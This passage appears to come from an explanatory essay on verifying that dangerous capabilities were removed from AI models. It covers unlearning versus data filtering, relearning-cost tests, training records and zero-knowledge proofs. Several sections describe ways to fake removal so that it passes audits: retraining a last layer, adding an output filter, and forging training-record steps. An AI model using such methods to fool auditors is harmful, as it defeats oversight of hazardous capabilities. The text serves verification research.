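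Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), blaming flaws in older network designs and weak tools for studying them. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of one early image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, but calls the overall argument a working hypothesis.

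Other research supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as the artificial features that researchers had been using in their place. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs at once. Switching off all but the most active 8 percent of neurons in the selected experts of a 35-billion-weight model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent.

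That test covered one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. If the number of neurons that handle a dangerous subject grows in the same way, finding them all will be harder in a large model.

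A neuron can also have a single function that it shares with hundreds of others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so researchers may be able to see how a model recalls it without being able to remove it cleanly.

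In one of their examples, a neuron in a Llama model with eight billion weights helps to produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is easy to describe, but deleting it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking could also affect its knowledge of the Bible.

This research therefore supports Cammarata's view that neurons are easier to understand than people thought, but it does not show that a capability occupies its own part of an ordinary model. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The better evidence that knowledge can be kept in one place comes from models designed for that purpose, particularly the low leakage in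 the Spanish experiment.

### What is untested in the largest models

Selective masking needs the most further testing. A model with a trillion weights is about 4,000 times larger than the Wikipedia model, and Shilov and colleagues measured the encouraging fall in leakage only in models with 8 million to 64 million weights. They did not use a mixture of experts, although many large models do. Their models were also too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills, so they measured how well the models predicted text about biology, not whether the models could help someone do biology.

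None of the language-model experiments shows what happens after the long additional training that turns a model into a capable assistant. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to act as chatbots or agents. A model that can reason for hours might work out some of what its developer removed, especially since, as Cloud and colleagues point out, general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Removing enough biology to prevent this could make the model useless for medicine.

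The research on neurons has a similar gap because it relies on open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs, but considers it reasonable to expect that some will.

The 5 percent penalty could also discourage developers, because it applies to the whole training run even if nobody ever asks for the capability to be removed. The developer must also choose which capability to isolate before training begins. If governments later agreed to ban a different one, the reserved weights would not contain it, and the developer would have to train a new model or try to remove the capability from the old one by unlearning.

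## How could an outsider check that a capability is gone?

To check whether a developer has removed a capability, an auditor can ask the model test questions, try to teach the capability back, examine a record of how the developer trained the model, or check a cryptographic proof that the developer ran a stated procedure. These are the four main kinds of evidence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest, although a proof is weak evidence if the procedure it covers doesn't reliably remove the capability.

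### Test questions

The simplest check is to ask the model about the removed subject and see whether it fails. Researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous weapons but harmless in itself.

A high score can come from guesswork. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

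A low score is harder to interpret, because a developer can fake one. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, did this for image classifiers in two ways. They faked the removal of a whole category of pictures by retraining only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into an answer. They faked the removal of particular pictures by leaving the model unchanged and adding a filter that recognized those pictures and returned answers typical of ones the model had never seen. About 97 percent of the time, the fakes passed checks based on the model's answers.

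Zhou and colleagues then compared the internal activity of the original and altered models on the same pictures, which exposed more than 99 percent of the fakes. But the developer has to hand over both models, and the auditor has to trust the software that reports their internal activity. Zhou and colleagues did not test this check on language models.

A model can also keep a capability without anyone cheating. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages, so an inspector could hardly have told them apart by asking test questions.

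The researchers then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it much faster, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

### Relearning cost

This experiment suggests a better test, which is to train the model on the removed subject and measure how quickly the capability returns. Relearning cost is the counterpart of restoration cost for a weapon:

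relearning cost = training needed to bring the capability back ÷ training needed by a model that never had it

A result near 0 means that the developer has only hidden the capability, while a result near 1 means that the model has no head start over a model that never learned the subject.

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia, using selective masking, a weak filter or a strict filter. For comparison, they used an ordinary unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. They then trained each model on half biology and half other text until it predicted biology as well as a model from which they had removed nothing.

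The strictly filtered model is the closest to one that never had the capability, so its 92 million tokens serve as the denominator:

| Method | Biology tokens needed | Relearning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 13 ÷ 92 = 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 85 ÷ 92 = 0.92 |
| Selective masking | 92 million | 92 ÷ 92 = 1.00 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 1 by definition |

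After ordinary unlearning, the model therefore got about six-sevenths of the way back to its old knowledge of biology. The results for the other three methods are too close to rank with confidence. The masked model was also slightly worse at everything else, which could have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the later part of its recovery looked like that of a weakly filtered model.

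The denominator is also approximate. Even the strict filter must have missed some biology, and a model trained on no biology might have needed more than 92 million tokens, which would lower all the ratios.

A capability can take little training to restore even when its relearning cost is one. The strictly filtered model needed about 184 million tokens, half of them biology and half other text. That is 5 percent of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia collection used to train the original model. A destroyed Pershing II had to be rebuilt from nothing, but a model without biology keeps what it learned about language and neighbouring subjects, which took most of the training.

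### How well does each method resist relearning?

Ordinary unlearning does badly when a model is trained further. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and found that such training consistently undid them within several hundred steps, and often far fewer.

More recent methods have improved test scores more than resistance to relearning. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 in one comparison of eight, against 0.83 for the next best, on a combined measure of forgetting and keeping other abilities. In a separate test, it still did worse after a single pass of training on the facts it had removed. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than its competitors but not as well as retraining without the data. *PrivUn* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks measure only outputs and do not test relearning.

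A model can regain little in a relearning test because unlearning broke it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 altered versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP questions, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Several others regained little because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities, and some regained nothing because they had lost nothing. An auditor therefore also has to measure the model's other abilities and confirm that the capability was missing when the test began.

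Filtering a subject out of the training data works much better than suppressing the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with suppressed knowledge. Further training on unrelated text also brought the suppressed knowledge back, but had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters for audits because companies routinely train models further for ordinary business reasons.

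But a capability removed by filtering training data can be restored. None of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, filtered or otherwise, resisted a combination of further training and a passage containing the answer. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that more training could recover what filtering had removed from protein models, and reported how much computing this took and its cost in dollars. Figures like these are probably more useful to an inspector than a verdict of "removed" or "not removed".

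Lee and colleagues found a way to get similar resistance from a model that has already learned the unwanted subject. They applied ordinary unlearning to the model and then used distillation, which means they trained a new model with random starting weights to imitate the first one's outputs. The new model picked up the first one's wanted abilities but not its hidden ones, and in some tests it relearned the unwanted subject almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had gone badly, as it did with RMU. The arithmetic model got only 62 percent of additions and subtractions right after RMU, compared with 80 percent after the best method.

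Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. The researchers then repaired the damaged model by training it to imitate the unlearned one. With a higher α, relearning was slower and the repair took more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

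Those results came from models with about 100 million weights. On a Google model with two billion weights, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to restore but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about 5 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training did.

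### What a relearning test leaves open

An auditor may fail to restore a capability that somebody with better data or more skill could restore. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by trying several training settings and counting the fastest recovery, and O'Brien and colleagues ran four versions of their main test. Such precautions make this kind of miss less likely, but the result always shows only what the auditor was able to do.

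To calculate the denominator, the auditor also needs a comparison model trained without biology. Nobody is likely to train a second frontier model just for this, so the auditor would have to estimate the figure from smaller models.

The test is also hazardous if it restores the capability, because the auditor then has the model that the developer was supposed to have eliminated, and someone has to make sure that no copy gets out. INF inspectors could check that an SS-20 had been destroyed without having to reassemble it.

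### Can the weights show what the developer deleted?

Suppose a developer says that it retrained a model without certain documents. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an auditor cannot confirm this by inspecting the new weights, because a developer can arrive at the same weights with or without the documents.

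One analogy compares a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend asks for a brick back, the builder can leave the castle alone and hand over an identical brick that another friend lent and that is still in the box. A builder who is good at painting can even make a different brick look like the one requested.

The argument works because each training step averages the changes to the weights over a batch of examples. Different batches can have nearly the same average, especially when they are large. Let b be the number of examples in a batch, σ the typical spread of the changes from single examples, and ε a small distance. Thudi and colleagues show that two random batches from the same source will produce changes within 2ε of each other with a probability of at least:

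(1 − σ² ÷ (bε²))²

If ε is a tenth of σ, the probability is at least 81 percent for batches of 1,000 examples and 98 percent for batches of 10,000. Auditors would demand a much closer match, but a cheater could also search for a good substitute instead of picking one at random.

A training record is open to the same trick. Researchers had designed such records, called proofs of learning, to show that somebody really did the work of training a model. They protect against a thief who has only the finished weights and would have to invent the whole history. A developer that wants to fake a deletion already has the true history and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues did this for a small model that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the substitutes reproduced the recorded weights to within about one part in a million. (They measured the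 distance between two sets of weights, so "one part" here is one unit of that distance.)

They concluded that nobody can define unlearning by its result. An auditor has to check the procedure instead.

This objection is about data, and it is weaker when applied to capabilities. Two identical files of weights have the same abilities and need the same amount of training to relearn a missing one, however the developer produced them. A relearning test therefore does not depend on the model's history. The objection matters when a developer offers that history as evidence, for example by saying that the model cannot contain any knowledge of virology because it was never trained on any.

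### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can check a training record by rerunning parts of it. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, along with the data used between them. The auditor picks some steps at random, repeats them and sees whether they lead to the next snapshot. If the developer forged 1 percent of the steps, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one forged step, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

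The auditor must then be able to recognize a forgery. Repeating a step exactly is difficult because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Thudi and colleagues worried that an auditor could mistake the discrepancy from a forged step for these rounding differences.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from honest reruns and from forgeries, and found that existing forgeries were usually far too inaccurate to pass as honest reruns. At ordinary numerical precision, honest reruns differed from the original by about a millionth at most, while replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times larger. At a coarser precision that many developers use to save computing, the forgery error was still about 100 times larger than the noise from honest reruns.

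Forgers did better when they replaced only one example in a batch, and in some cases the error was no larger than the noise. The error grew quickly as they replaced more examples, so hiding a whole subject should be much harder than hiding one person's record. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, randomly chosen data will almost never pass as a substitute. The proof does not cover data engineered to pass, which a determined cheat would presumably use.

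Suliman and colleagues also warn that an auditor can set the threshold wrongly. In one of their examples, an auditor sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ on its own chip and rejects anything larger. An honest developer that used another type of chip could produce errors of 10⁻⁶ and fail. The error was exactly zero when the chips and software were the same and certain speed-ups were turned off. That would suit an agreement that gave inspectors access to the developer's own hardware. The largest model in these tests had under six million weights, so the size of the errors in a run across thousands of chips is unknown.

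The record also has to stay secret, since it contains everything a rival would need to copy the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes rerunning the samples in a data centre that both sides trust. Individual chips would also save occasional snapshots of their memory, which the developer's record would have to match. The paper estimates that the snapshots would take one to five years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also classes this kind of record as still needing research.

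Even a genuine record shows only which data the developer used, so someone still has to read the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn effectively from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so sorting documents by topic would miss some of the relevant text.

The developer could also train the model a little more after the record ends, and relearning a removed capability takes only a small amount of computing. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data but perhaps not one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing.

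*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests accounting for every job that a data centre runs and showing that the jobs add up to its full capacity. The accounts would have to be very exact to reveal relearning. The main relearning test by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, so a job of that size would use about one part in 7,000 of a day's capacity. The developer could also run the job on chips elsewhere.

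### Proving it without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs, which also inspired the warhead comparison at Princeton, could let a developer prove facts about a model without revealing its weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights, so that it cannot swap them later. It then runs the agreed calculation and produces a proof that anyone can check against the fingerprint.

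Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report on a light form of further training that changes only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of this training takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For a model with seven billion weights, a single step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which the program has to handle one layer at a time.

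At that rate, a developer could prove a run of 350 steps in 12 to 24 hours on one chip. If the same ratio applied to full training, a run that took a month would take about 80 years to prove on the same hardware.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a proof that a developer has retrained a model without the deleted data, with defences against forged records. An auditor would most like to verify that claim, but *ZK-APEX* (2025) considers such proofs impractical because they cover a full retraining. It proposes proofs of approximate unlearning, which need much less computation. But methods of that general kind have mostly failed relearning tests in language models. Even if a developer proved that it had run RMU, the model would probably still have most of the capability.

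A developer can more easily prove how a finished model performs. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. It then proves the model's score. For a text of 512 tokens, proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the result in under half a second. Proving the calculations for a thousand such texts would take about a day and a half with the largest model.

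Liang and colleagues deliberately leave out how the developer trained the model. Their method would defeat the filter that Zhou and colleagues added to a classifier, because the proof covers only the declared calculation. It would not expose a model whose last layer the developer had retrained, because the commitment would include the retrained weights.

The two kinds of proof could in principle be combined into a relearning test in which the auditor never sees the weights. The auditor would choose some training text, and the developer would prove that it had trained the model on that text and that the model still failed afterwards. A few hundred training steps seem affordable at current prices, but 10,000 would take two to four weeks on one chip. A model that resisted the light form of training might also still relearn the capability under the full form.

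Xia and colleagues describe some less demanding substitutes. Secure chips can provide evidence of what they have run, but the auditor has to trust the company that made them, which might be hard for a country whose rival designs the chips. Several operators can repeat the same calculation and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest.

### Who pays?

| Evidence | Cost to the auditor | Cost to the developer |
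|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Writing good questions | Almost nothing |
| Relearning test | Tens of chip-hours for a model with seven billion weights | Giving access to the weights |
| Training record | Rerunning a sample of steps and reading the data | Storing snapshots and disclosing the data to a trusted site |
| Cryptographic proof | Seconds | About 1,000 times the computing of the steps it covers |

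Under the INF Treaty, the owner paid to destroy its missiles and the other country paid to send inspectors. A relearning test splits the costs in much the same way. O'Brien and colleagues' test took 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $140 at $4 per chip-hour, the rate the study of protein models assumes for a slightly older chip. A frontier model would cost far more to test, but still much less than it cost to train. The larger burden on the developer is the risk of letting outsiders train a model whose weights it wants to keep secret.

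Cryptographic proofs remove that risk and move nearly all the cost to the developer. Training records fall in between. Thudi and colleagues expected checking a training run to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggested that a regulator could do it for them. In an agreement between countries, the two sides would probably have to share the cost of a trusted data centre.

The developer can reduce the work for everyone by choosing a removal method that resists relearning. Filtering the training data adds very little compute to training, whereas distilling the model afterward needed at least 60 percent of the compute of a full retraining in Lee and colleagues' strongest tests.
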